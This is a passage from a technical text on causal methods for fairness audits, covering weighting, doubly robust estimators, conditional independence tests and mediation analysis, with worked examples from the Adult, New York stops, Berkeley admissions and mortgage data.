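The ATE calculation above is a stratified difference in means. It works when there are few strata and each has plenty of people. Otherwise the analyst has to model how either the outcome or the attribute depends on the covariates.

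Inverse probability weighting uses a model of the attribute. It divides each person's outcome by the probability of that person's own group given the covariates:

ATE estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [AᵢYᵢ/e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − e(Xᵢ))]

In region 1, each member of group 1 has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. Over the three regions, the 112 approvals in group 1 have a weighted total of 120 + 60 + 80 = 260, which estimates how many of the 1,000 applicants the bank would approve if it believed they were all members of group 1. The weighted total for the 272 approvals in group 0 is 400, so the difference is again −140 out of 1,000. The weights also show where positivity is weak, because when a few are very large, the result depends on a few people.

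Matching estimates the effect on group 1 by pairing each of its members with one or more similar members of group 0 and averaging the differences in outcome. With many covariates, an exact match may not exist, so analysts often match on the propensity score instead. In region 3, the 380 members of group 1 would have to share 20 partners from group 0.

A doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of model. Let m(x) be the predicted approval rate for group 1 and ê(x) the estimated propensity score. The estimate of E[Y(1)] is

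(1/n) Σᵢ [m(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))/ê(Xᵢ)]

The first term predicts an outcome for everybody, and the second corrects the predictions by the errors that they make for actual members of group 1. A second estimate of the same form gives E[Y(0)]. If μ(x) is the true average of Y(1) at x, the error that remains at x in a large sample is

(m(x) − μ(x)) × (1 − e(x)/ê(x))

The bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the propensity model, so it is zero if either model is right. Suppose the outcome model predicts a rate of 0.5 for group 1 in region 1, where the true rate is 0.3. With the correct propensity score of 0.05, the correction is −0.2 and the estimate is 0.3. If the outcome model is right instead, its errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero whatever the weights are.

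When both models are wrong, the result can be better or worse than the outcome model alone. With the prediction of 0.5, an estimated score of 0.10 gives 0.4, which halves the error, but an estimated score of 0.02 gives 0, which is further from the truth than 0.5. The method also does not protect against a hidden confounder or a missing group.

### Incomes and police stops

In 2019, Khademi and colleagues gave an early demonstration of causal estimation for group fairness by applying weighting and matching to three datasets. For FACE, which concerns the ATE, they weighted each person by P(A=a)/P(A=a | X=x) and regressed the outcome on the attribute and the covariates. For FACT, which concerns the effect on group 1, they tried five kinds of matching and ran a similar regression on the matched people. Both regressions were logistic, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes and gives odds ratios.

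The Adult analysis covered 46,033 people, and the outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The New York analysis used 7,593 complete records of stops in 2014, restricted to men described in the paper as Black-Hispanic or white. Each record had 73 covariates, and the outcome was arrest.

Exact matching, which requires identical covariates, found no pairs in any dataset. The other methods gave these results:

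| Method | Adult: odds ratio, women to men | p-value | Stops: odds ratio, Black-Hispanic to white | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, weighting | 0.34 | 0.003 | 1.31 | 0.030 |
| FACT, nearest propensity score | 0.53 | <0.001 | 1.05 | 0.788 |
| FACT, nearest score within a limit | 0.52 | <0.001 | 1.28 | 0.124 |
| FACT, nearest covariates within that limit | 0.56 | <0.001 | 1.38 | 0.078 |
| FACT, full matching | 0.56 | <0.001 | 1.17 | 0.364 |

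Full matching, which the authors preferred, puts people into sets that each contain both groups. If 30% of a group of men earn more than $50,000, an odds ratio of 0.34 implies that about 13% of comparable women do, and an odds ratio of 0.56 implies about 19%.

The direction of the Adult result is consistent, but its size is doubtful. The coefficient behind the 0.34 has a standard error of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the stops, even though the stops have a sixth as many records. A few people with very large weights would produce such a large standard error, and a column that nearly determines sex would produce such weights. Full matching kept 13,330 women and 15,320 men and dropped 38% of the records. If many of those dropped were husbands and wives, the 0.56 mainly describes people who were not living with a spouse.

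For the stops, Khademi and colleagues conclude that FACE and FACT disagree because only FACE shows a significant effect, but the estimates don't support this. The value 1.31 is well inside the 95% confidence interval for full matching (about 0.84 to 1.63), and one of the other matching estimates is larger than 1.31. The data are compatible with a moderate effect under both criteria, and also with almost no effect under either.

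The third dataset was a simulation of 1,000 people in which the attribute had no effect. The estimates were zero apart from rounding error, although two of them were statistically significant. This was an easy test because the simulated outcome was an exact linear function of the covariates, with no random variation. An ordinary regression would have passed it without weighting or matching.

Khademi and colleagues also describe their estimators as doubly robust. This is true of a weighted linear regression but not fully true of odds ratios, because an odds ratio among people with the same covariates generally differs from the one for the whole population, even when the weights are correct and there is no confounding.

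They then checked for hidden confounding with Rosenbaum's Γ, up to 10. On Adult, the result from full matching held up to Γ = 4.5, and the others held over the whole range. This is reassuring about hidden common causes, but those were never the main worry for sex. On the stops, they report limits of 3 for full matching and 8.5 for one other method, and no change for the remaining two. Calling these null results "robust" is a mistake, because the method's upper bound on the p-value only rises with Γ. An insignificant result therefore stays insignificant whether or not hidden bias is masking an effect.

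A footnote in Khademi and colleagues' paper matters more than the sensitivity analysis. In it, they write that adjustment may be unnecessary for gender and race, because other covariates are unlikely to cause them, and that their estimates therefore probably represent direct rather than total effects. The argument against adjustment is sound for sex but doubtful for race, because ancestry links race to family circumstances. Occupation, hours and marital status are likely mediators of the effect of sex on income, so the adjusted estimates omit part of the total effect. In the public Adult file, about 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000, an odds ratio of about 0.28. If nothing confounds the effect of sex, this unadjusted ratio is closer to the total effect than either adjusted estimate. Even for sex, though, holding later variables fixed isolates a direct effect only under further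 assumptions about those variables.

### Testing conditional parity

An auditor may only want to test whether conditional parity, Y ⊥ A | X, holds, without estimating an average effect. With a few discrete strata, the auditor can simply shuffle the group labels at random within each stratum, recalculate the gaps, and repeat this many times. If conditional parity holds, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle, so the observed gaps should look like those from the shuffled data. This gives the test the correct false-alarm rate for any sample size.

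How the strata are combined still affects the result. For the six Berkeley departments, the standard pooled test, the Mantel-Haenszel test, gives a p-value of about 0.2, while summing separate test statistics for each department gives about 0.003. Department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and the pooled test averages this gap with those in departments where the gap was small or favored men.

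The auditor also has to choose the covariates X before testing. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity in the Berkeley admissions case, so a test that rejects statistical parity also rejects counterfactual fairness. That rejection could be due entirely to which departments women applied to.

### Continuous covariates

If X contains an exact income or a precise location, almost every stratum holds one person, and shuffling within strata changes nothing. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no other test fully avoids the problem. At any sample size, if a test's false-alarm rate is at most α (say, 5%) for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its chance of detecting any violation is also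 at most α, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

The theorem requires only the covariates to be continuous, so it covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups. It does not hold for discrete covariates or when the auditor knows the distribution of A given X. An experimenter who randomly assigns names to CVs knows this distribution and can therefore run an exact test, however detailed the CVs are.

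*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the general problem is so hard. Two variables are each the sum of random noise and the thirtieth decimal place of a third variable. They are independent once that decimal place is fixed, but they look strongly dependent and the third variable looks irrelevant. Something similar could happen if the last digits of application numbers encode the branch. If branches differ both in whom they serve and in how many they approve, then the group and the decision are related through digits that an analyst would normally treat as noise.

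Rounding the covariates makes exact tests possible again, but it changes the hypothesis. Suppose the approval rate rises by one percentage point for every two points of credit score, and the auditor puts scores from 600 to 650 in one band. If group 0 averages 635 in that band and group 1 averages 615, the approval gap is 10 percentage points even though the bank treats equal scores equally. So in practice, auditors keep the exact values and assume that approval rates change smoothly with the covariates.

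### Residuals and kernels

Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the required assumption fairly easy to judge. The auditor predicts the attribute from the covariates, predicts the outcome from the covariates, and multiplies what each prediction leaves unexplained:

Rᵢ = (Aᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ))

where ĝ(x) is the predicted outcome for people with covariates x, regardless of group. Under conditional parity the average of R should be close to zero. The test divides √n times that average by the standard deviation of R and compares the result with a normal distribution. It is valid in large samples if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, along with some milder conditions. As with doubly robust estimation, accuracy in one model can make up for inaccuracy in the other.

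With perfect predictions, the average of R equals the sum over x of P(X=x) × e(x)(1 − e(x)) × the gap at x. This is the overlap-weighted gap up to a scale factor, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel. At the bank in table two, e(x)(1 − e(x)) is 0.16 in both regions and the gaps are +0.1 and −0.1. The average of R is exactly zero, and this test cannot detect the violation with any amount of data.

Kernel tests avoid the cancellation by comparing pairs of people. A kernel k is a function that is large when two people have similar covariates and small otherwise. For a yes-or-no outcome, a simple version of the test statistic is the average over all pairs of

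k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) × Rᵢ × Rⱼ

In table two, R averages +0.016 in region 1 and −0.016 in region 2. The product of the R values for two people from the same region is positive on average in both regions, so the two violations add up. For outcomes such as salary, additional kernels on the outcome let the test detect differences in spread or shape as well as in averages.

The width of the kernel determines what the test can detect. In simulations by He and colleagues, the dependence changed sign as the covariate increased. A wide kernel averaged out the positive and negative dependence, and a narrow one left too few similar pairs. Choosing the width that gave the strongest signal improved detection but raised the false-alarm rate when the predictions were poor.

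Poor predictions cause false alarms because both models tend to err at the same covariate values. If both underpredict at high incomes, their residuals are positive together there, which the test counts as evidence of a link between group and outcome. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, the false alarm rate was 21% when the same feature of the covariates drove both the predictions and the dependence being tested, and 10% when different features did. Auditors usually aim for 5%. Collecting more decisions without improving the models raises the rate until a false alarm is almost certain. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, reduce the problem by fitting the models on separate parts of the data, so that their errors are less likely to coincide.

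### Car insurance in four states

Statisticians often try these tests on car insurance prices that the news organisation ProPublica collected for a 2017 investigation. The data, described in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* (2023), give the price that each company would charge the same hypothetical customer in each postal area of California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. The attribute is whether the area has a large non-white population, and the covariate is a measure of driving risk. Conditional parity would mean that areas with equal risk have the same distribution of prices, whether or not they have a large non-white population.

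That paper also analyses tests based on prediction, which check whether knowing A improves a forecast of Y from X. If the forecast without A has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, A can improve it merely by making up for the missing curvature. With enough data, such a test then always rejects, even when conditional parity holds. The paper proposes fitting one forecast that uses A, averaging it over the values of A likely at each x, and testing whether the averaging made it worse. Under conditional parity, averaging can only improve the forecast, so the test has some room for error before it wrongly rejects conditional parity.

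This caution lowers power. Pogodin and colleagues ran several tests on the insurance data, and all of them rejected conditional parity in all four states, except for two versions of the averaging test that did not reject it in California. After Pogodin and colleagues corrected one of those versions for its bias towards not rejecting, it rejected parity in California too. An insurer there could have cited the original test as evidence of equal treatment, when the result was probably due to the test.

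### Repeated audits

An auditor who tests a bank's new decisions every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the bank always satisfies conditional parity. Sequential tests let the auditor keep checking and stop at any time while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) builds one from a kernel test. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each new batch of records, with a payoff that is positive on average only if conditional parity fails. The auditor rejects parity if the money reaches 20 units. If parity holds, no betting strategy gains on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

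The guarantee is exact only if the auditor knows how the payoff would behave under parity. He and Sutherland have to estimate that behavior, so they prove a looser limit that rises with the prediction errors and the length of the audit. They also report a 2026 extension of the impossibility theorem to sequential tests.

Shuffling prices among areas with similar risk produced a version of the insurance data in which parity roughly holds. On these data, two earlier sequential tests raised false alarms almost every time. A third rarely did, but it had little power on the real data. The new test kept false alarms low in all four states and detected the real disparity about as well as the others or better. Shuffling creates only one of the many ways in which parity could hold, so the results are good evidence for data like these and weaker evidence for other audits.

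### When a test does not reject

Conditional parity is the null hypothesis in these tests, so a failure to reject it is evidence for parity only if the test would probably have detected a violation large enough to matter. A test may miss such a violation because the sample is too small, the violations cancel out, or the test is too conservative. Where positivity fails, the records contain no comparison between groups that could reveal a violation.

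A measure of distance from parity, such as those of Vologdin and colleagues, gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. But it is zero only if the recorded proportions match exactly, and chance alone usually prevents that, so it needs a margin of error too.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, argue that exact equality is too strict a standard for a model, and that a difference between 73% and 73.5% should not count as unfair. Their test changes the sensitive input to a model and rejects fairness only if the distribution of outputs moves by more than a tolerance ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, they suggest a tolerance of zero for race, up to 0.1 for gender and more for age, but these values do not translate directly into approvals or refusals. Allowing a tolerance is sensible, although these values need more justification than the paper gives. Fairness is still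 the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes the test less likely to detect an unfair model.

To demonstrate parity, an auditor has to reverse the hypotheses, presuming that the gap exceeds the tolerance and dropping that presumption only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. With approval rates near 40% and 500 applicants in each group, a 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the observed gap. Showing that the gap is below 2 points would require about 4,600 applicants in each group even if the observed gap were exactly zero, and as many again in every further stratum where the auditor wants to show the same.

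## Covariates that the attribute itself affects

Conditional parity, Y ⊥ A | X, means that the attribute has no total effect if the covariates precede it, and no direct effect (the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the covariates) if the covariates are mediators. Suppose a bank approves equal shares of both groups in every region. If group membership didn't influence where people live, and the three assumptions hold, then it didn't affect the distribution of decisions. If landlords kept one group out of the region where the bank approves the largest share of applicants, the bank's records would look the same, but group membership may have prevented some people from getting loans.

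From here on, X stands only for covariates that precede the attribute, and W for a covariate that the attribute may affect. The condition to interpret is then Y ⊥ A | X, W.

Treating a covariate as a mediator also changes the definition of the treatment. Region can be a mediator only if A includes what landlords perceived years earlier as well as what the loan officer perceives. An earlier treatment has more possible confounders and, when the attribute is race, a less definite meaning.

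### Direct and indirect effects

Let W(a) be the value the mediator would take if we set the attribute to a, and let Y(a, w) be the outcome if we set the attribute to a and the mediator to w. The potential outcome used so far lets the mediator respond to the attribute, so Y(a) = Y(a, W(a)). A direct effect is the attribute's effect on the outcome when we prevent that response.

The controlled direct effect gives everyone the same value of the mediator:

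CDE(w) = E[Y(1, w) − Y(0, w)]

For the bank, the controlled direct effect is the effect group membership would have on approval if every applicant lived in region w. There is one such effect for each region.

The natural direct effect lets each person keep the mediator value that he or she would have had under A=0:

NDE = E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0))]

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the natural direct effect with a hiring example in which men are the reference group. The effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. It can differ from every controlled direct effect. If a bank penalises group 1 only in region 2, group membership has no natural direct effect on an applicant who would have lived in region 1 as a member of group 0.

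The interventional direct effect replaces the person's own mediator value with a random draw, G, from a fixed distribution among people with the same X:

IDE = E[Y(1, G) − Y(0, G)]

The draw might use the distribution for all applicants or only the one for group 0. Either way, it can place applicants in a region where they would never have lived.

Indirect effects need a different approach, because fixing a variable can block the path through it but cannot block the direct path. Pearl's solution is to keep the attribute at 0 and change the mediator to the value it would have had under A=1:

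NIE = E[Y(0, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0))]

Pearl suggests using this natural indirect effect to predict the difference in hiring between men and women that would remain if a law stopped employers from learning applicants' sex. The prediction assumes that employers would then treat everyone as they had treated men.

The NDE and the NIE do not generally add up to the total effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes two decompositions that do:

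E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0))] + E[Y(1, W(1)) − Y(1, W(0))]

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, W(1))] + E[Y(0, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0))]

In each line, the first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. The direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would take under A=0 in the first line and under A=1 in the second line.

### The loan tables with region as a mediator

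In a variant of the two-region bank example, landlords steered people to one region or the other according to their group. As before, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in region 1. We also assume that nothing confounds group membership, and that no hidden factor affects both where people live and whether the bank approves them. The raw gap is then the total effect, the gap within each region is the controlled direct effect there, and the other direct effects are weighted averages of those two gaps.

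| Effect of being in group 1 | Weight on region 1 | Table one | Table two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, everyone in region 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Controlled, everyone in region 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Natural direct, region as under A=0 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Interventional direct, region drawn from all applicants | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural direct, region as under A=1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Total | | −0.24 | −0.30 |

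In table one the bank approves the same share of both groups in each region, so every direct effect is zero. The total effect is −0.24, and all of it is indirect:

0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.24

When region came before the attribute, the same 1,000 records gave a total effect of zero.

In table two, the sign of the direct effect depends on the reference group. If region is held as it would be under A=0, the direct effect is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = +0.06, which leaves −0.36 for the indirect effect. If region is held as it would be under A=1, the direct effect is −0.06 and the indirect effect is −0.24. Both calculations are correct, so the bank and group 1 could each cite the one that favors their side. For a complaint about how the bank treats members of group 1 where they actually live, −0.06 is the relevant number.

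The interventional effect in table two is zero although the bank treats the groups differently in both regions. A direct effect of zero is therefore a weaker finding than conditional parity, just as a zero ATE was when region was a confounder. Conditional parity within regions makes every direct effect in the table zero, so an analyst who finds parity doesn't have to choose among these effects.

### Four conditions

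To calculate these effects from records, let D(w, x) be the gap in average outcome between the groups among people with W=w and X=x. The formulas are

CDE(w) = Σₓ P(X=x) × D(w, x)

NDE = Σₓ P(X=x) Σ_w P(W=w | A=0, X=x) × D(w, x)

IDE = Σₓ P(X=x) Σ_w P(G=w | X=x) × D(w, x)

NIE = Σₓ P(X=x) Σ_w E[Y | A=0, W=w, X=x] × (P(W=w | A=1, X=x) − P(W=w | A=0, X=x))

Besides consistency and positivity, they depend on the conditions below, which *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) attributes to Pearl.

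| Condition | Meaning | Direct effects that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a, w) ⊥ A \| X | No hidden confounding of attribute and outcome | All |
| Y(a, w) ⊥ W \| A, X | No hidden confounding of mediator and outcome | All |
| W(a) ⊥ A \| X | No hidden confounding of attribute and mediator | Natural, and interventional if G follows one group's distribution |
| Y(a, w) ⊥ W(a*) \| X | Cross-world independence | Natural only |

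*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* notes that identifying the total effect requires only that there be no attribute–outcome confounding. Identifying a direct effect requires further assumptions, which randomising the attribute does not guarantee. For example, even if sex is determined by chance, women do not choose engineering at random, so field of study and the outcome may still share causes.

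The hard part of the natural direct effect is the average of Y(1, W(0)), which combines an outcome under A=1 with a mediator value under A=0. Splitting people by that mediator value gives

E[Y(1, W(0)) | X=x] = Σ_w E[Y(1, w) | W(0)=w, X=x] × P(W(0)=w | X=x)

The cross-world condition lets us drop "W(0)=w" from the first factor. That factor then equals E[Y | A=1, W=w, X=x] by the attribute–outcome and mediator–outcome conditions, and the second factor equals P(W=w | A=0, X=x) by the attribute–mediator condition.

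For the bank, cross-world independence means that knowing the region where someone would have lived as a member of group 0 would not help predict the decisions that person would receive as a member of group 1. We cannot observe the same person under both group memberships, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) stresses that even an experiment could not verify the condition. It often fails when the attribute affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that it can fail even without such a variable.

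An invented example illustrates how. Half the people in each group have savings, which the bank's records omit. Landlords house group 0's savers in region 1 and its non-savers in region 2, but they assign members of group 1 to regions at random. The bank approves 60% of group 0 applicants in each region and 60% of group 1 applicants in region 1. For group 1 applicants from region 2, the officer asks about savings and approves 90% of savers and 30% of non-savers.

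In the records, both groups have a 60% approval rate in both regions, so conditional parity holds and the formula gives an NDE of zero. Savings do not confound region and approval within either group, because they affect region only in group 0 and approval only in group 1. But if members of group 1 lived where they would have lived as members of group 0, savers would live in region 1 and be approved 60% of the time, while the others would live in region 2 and be approved 30% of the time. Their average approval rate would be 45%, so the true NDE is −0.15.

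The interventional direct effect for this bank is zero, because drawing region at random breaks the link between savings and address. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the same formulas hold if we drop the cross-world condition and modify the definitions of the natural effects. However, an interventional effect may not describe what happens to any actual person.

Interventional effects also allow for recorded variables that the attribute affects and that confound the mediator with the outcome. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (Zhang, Shan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a study of how race affects life satisfaction, with perceived discrimination as the mediator. Race may affect socioeconomic status, which may then affect both perceived discrimination and life satisfaction. An analyst who has recorded socioeconomic status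 can still estimate the interventional effects with a longer formula, but these effects need not add up to the ATE.

### When nobody knows which came first

Variables with the same name can be confounders in one setting and mediators in another. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) sorts the covariates into confounders and mediators, and lists zip code as an example of a confounder. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) treats an applicant's location as a mediator, because religious people in its example choose to live near places of worship. Either choice can be right, depending on how people came to live where they do.

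Whether a covariate confounds or mediates an attribute's effect often depends on timing. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, whereas position in adulthood is more likely to mediate it. The analyst has to decide between the two from knowledge of the setting, because statistical analysis generally can't distinguish them, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*.

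A natural hope is for one formula that works in both cases. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, proves that no formula always gives the ATE when W is a confounder and the natural direct effect when W is a mediator. The proof uses a single set of records that either story could have produced. Scaled up to 800 loan applicants, the records are:

| | W=0 | W=1 |
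|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 100% refused (300 people) | 100% refused (100 people) |
| Group 1 | 100% refused (100 people) | 100% approved (300 people) |

The gap between the groups is 0 at W=0 and 1 at W=1. If W is a confounder, we average the gaps using the distribution of W in the whole population, where half have W=1, so the ATE is 1/2. If W is a mediator, we use the distribution of W in group 0, where a quarter have W=1, so the NDE is 1/4. A formula applied to these records gives the same number in both cases, so it can't be correct for both.

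The problem disappears if the gap is the same at every value of W, since the weights then don't matter. Ghassami calls this condition no additive interaction. When it fails, the difference between the two weighted averages is at most the range of the gaps multiplied by the distance between the two distributions of W. In table two, the gaps range from −0.1 to +0.1, and the share living in region 1 is 50% among all applicants and 80% in group 0. The maximum difference is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which equals the actual difference between the two averages, 0 and +0.06.

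Ghassami's alternative is to weight by the whole population in both cases:

ψ = Σₓ P(X=x) Σ_w P(W=w | X=x) × D(w, x)

If W is a confounder, ψ is the ATE. If W is a mediator, ψ is the interventional direct effect with G drawn from everyone who has the same X. Ghassami also proves that no other weights have this property, provided the weights do not depend on the outcomes.

The choice can change a study's conclusion. Ghassami analysed survey data on 4,287 American adults to see whether PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, raise uric acid in the blood. Poor kidney function may cause PFAS to accumulate, or PFAS may damage the kidneys. The estimate of ψ was 0.25 mg/dL (95% interval 0.12 to 0.45), while the estimated natural direct effect was 0.10 mg/dL (−0.03 to 0.23), with an interval that includes zero.

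If an auditor finds conditional parity, the ambiguity about direct effects does not matter, because every D(w, x) is zero and so is any weighted average of them. The total effect is still unknown. In table one, ψ is zero in both cases, but the total effect is 0 if region is a confounder and −0.24 if region is a mediator. Ghassami's two scenarios also leave out variables that are both confounders and mediators. For example, an applicant's income may reflect both inherited wealth, which shares a cause with race, and employers' discrimination, which is an effect of race.

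*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results can depend on whether a covariate is labelled a confounder or a mediator. In Adult, a dataset of American incomes, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, the paper's software attributed about 16 of those points to a direct effect of sex. A second analysis used native country and "relationship", a person's place in the household, as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was then about 17 points, but the total effect of sex was half a point, and the software attributed almost all of the gap to confounding by relationship.

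Berarducci and colleagues conclude that the second analysis shows no substantial discrimination, but that conclusion comes from labeling relationship a confounder. Being a husband or a wife cannot cause a person's sex, and it is hard to name a common cause of sex and marriage. If relationship is a mediator and nothing confounds sex, the total effect is the whole 17 points. Positivity is also weak for husbands and wives, whether relationship is treated as a confounder or a mediator.

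### Berkeley

Berkeley's six largest departments admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 14 points. On the usual reading, department choice is a mediator, so equal admission rates within departments mean that sex has no direct effect on admission. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with an imaginary university that has two departments and ignores sex in admissions. Men are 20 points more likely than women to apply to the department whose admission rate is 70 points higher. The resulting gap is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, all of it an indirect effect through department choice.

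In the records for the six departments, the split between direct and indirect effects depends on whose pattern of applications is used. With men's pattern, women's departmental rates would give an overall admission rate of about 51%, compared with men's actual 44%, so the natural direct effect of being a woman is about +7 points and the indirect effect about −21. With women's pattern, the departments would have admitted about 30% at either sex's rates, so the direct effect is close to zero and the indirect effect about −14. The results differ mainly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men and few women applied there. Neither result suggests discrimination against women.

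Both calculations assume that nothing hidden affects department choice and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Peter Bickel, who co-wrote the original study. Bhadane and colleagues recount that Kruskal constructed an example in which an unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, made the analysis by department misleading. They add that skill in a department's subject could have the same effect.

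Conditioning on a covariate that the attribute affects can be misleading. Suppose a university has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Half of each sex are well prepared, but the records don't include preparation. Being well prepared raises an applicant's chance of admission by 40 percentage points, and the university lowers every woman's chance by 15 points. The department has no effect on anyone's chance.

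| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, well prepared | 80% (400 of 500) | 65% (130 of 200) |
| Department 1, others | 40% (120 of 300) | No applicants |
| Department 1, all | 65% (520 of 800) | 65% (130 of 200) |
| Department 2, well prepared | No applicants | 65% (195 of 300) |
| Department 2, others | 40% (80 of 200) | 25% (125 of 500) |
| Department 2, all | 40% (80 of 200) | 40% (320 of 800) |
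| Both departments | 60% (600 of 1,000) | 45% (450 of 1,000) |

The university's records show equal admission rates for men and women in each department and a 15-point gap overall, with most women applying to the department that admits fewer people. The gap is entirely direct, although the usual reading of these records is that it is entirely indirect. Department choice is a collider here, because both sex and preparation affect it. Only the best-prepared women apply to department 1, and only the less prepared men apply to department 2, so the women in each department are better prepared than the men. This advantage exactly offsets the penalty against women, which makes the admission rates in each department equal.

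Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a hidden cause and ask what the Berkeley data can still show. They assume that nothing hidden affects both sex and either of the other variables. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d

P(admitted, d | women) + P(rejected, d | men) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes exchanged. The first term is the share of applicants who, as women, would apply to d and get in. The second is the share who, as men, would apply to d and be turned away. If sex does not affect the decision, no applicant can belong to both sets, so the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Statisticians call these instrumental-variable inequalities. Bhadane and colleagues show that several definitions of "no direct effect", including a controlled direct effect of zero in every department, lead to this same test, while a natural direct effect of zero leads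 to a weaker one.

Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequalities. Two other statistical procedures also did not reject the inequalities. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley cannot be decided from these records, because the inequalities can hold with or without discrimination.

The test was almost certain to give this result. For any department, the sum can't exceed the share of women who applied there plus the share of men who did. The largest such total is about 45%, for department C, so no pattern of admission decisions in these six departments could have raised the sum above 100%. The corresponding bounds on the controlled direct effect are also uninformative. In department A, the effect of being a woman on an applicant's chance of admission could be anywhere from about −83 to +80 percentage points. More data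 on the same three variables would not narrow that range, but records of applicants' qualifications might.

### Mortgages in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) splits the racial gap in mortgage refusals into direct and indirect parts, using data on 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 9.5% of white applicants and 17.0% of Black applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. The mediators are the applicant's income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The covariates describe the neighbourhood's income and minority population.

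Rajamanickam estimates a total effect of 7.9 points from a random subsample of 30,000 applications. The interventional direct effect is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.6, and the indirect effect is 6.1 points, or 77% of the total. Whether lenders may justify the indirect effect is a separate question. Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but both proofs behind this claim contain errors.

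The first proof is meant to show that hidden causes of both the mediators and the lender's decision do no harm. Rajamanickam accepts that such causes exist and names inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment among them. The proof assumes only that Y(a, w) and W(a) are each independent of A given X. It then equates

E[Y(a, w) | A=a, X=x] with E[Y | A=a, W=w, X=x]

Consistency lets us replace Y(a, w) with Y only for people who actually have W=w. Those people represent everyone with A=a and X=x only if the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause, yet the proof is presented as not needing this condition. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that analysts must account for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, using suitable proxies for any they have not recorded.

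The invented university is a counterexample to the proof. Preparation is unrelated to sex, so both of Rajamanickam's independence assumptions hold, but the formula gives an interventional direct effect of zero when the true effect is −15 points. In the mortgage data, the 1.9-point figure may overstate the direct effect of race if Black applicants have less family wealth than white applicants with the same recorded finances and lenders take that wealth into account. The figure may understate the effect if unrecorded strengths helped some Black applicants reach the same recorded finances despite greater obstacles.

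The second proof is meant to show that the interventional direct effect can't exceed the natural one as long as worse finances never improve anyone's chance of approval. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex or concave function, but the assumption only guarantees an increasing one. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts and steady jobs and the other half have low debts and insecure jobs, whatever their race. A lender refuses Black applicants who have both high debts and insecure jobs and approves everyone else, so higher debt never helps anyone. No applicant has that combination, so the natural direct effect is zero. Drawing debts at random, regardless of job security, would give it to a quarter of applicants, so the interventional direct effect is 25 points, which contradicts the proof's conclusion.

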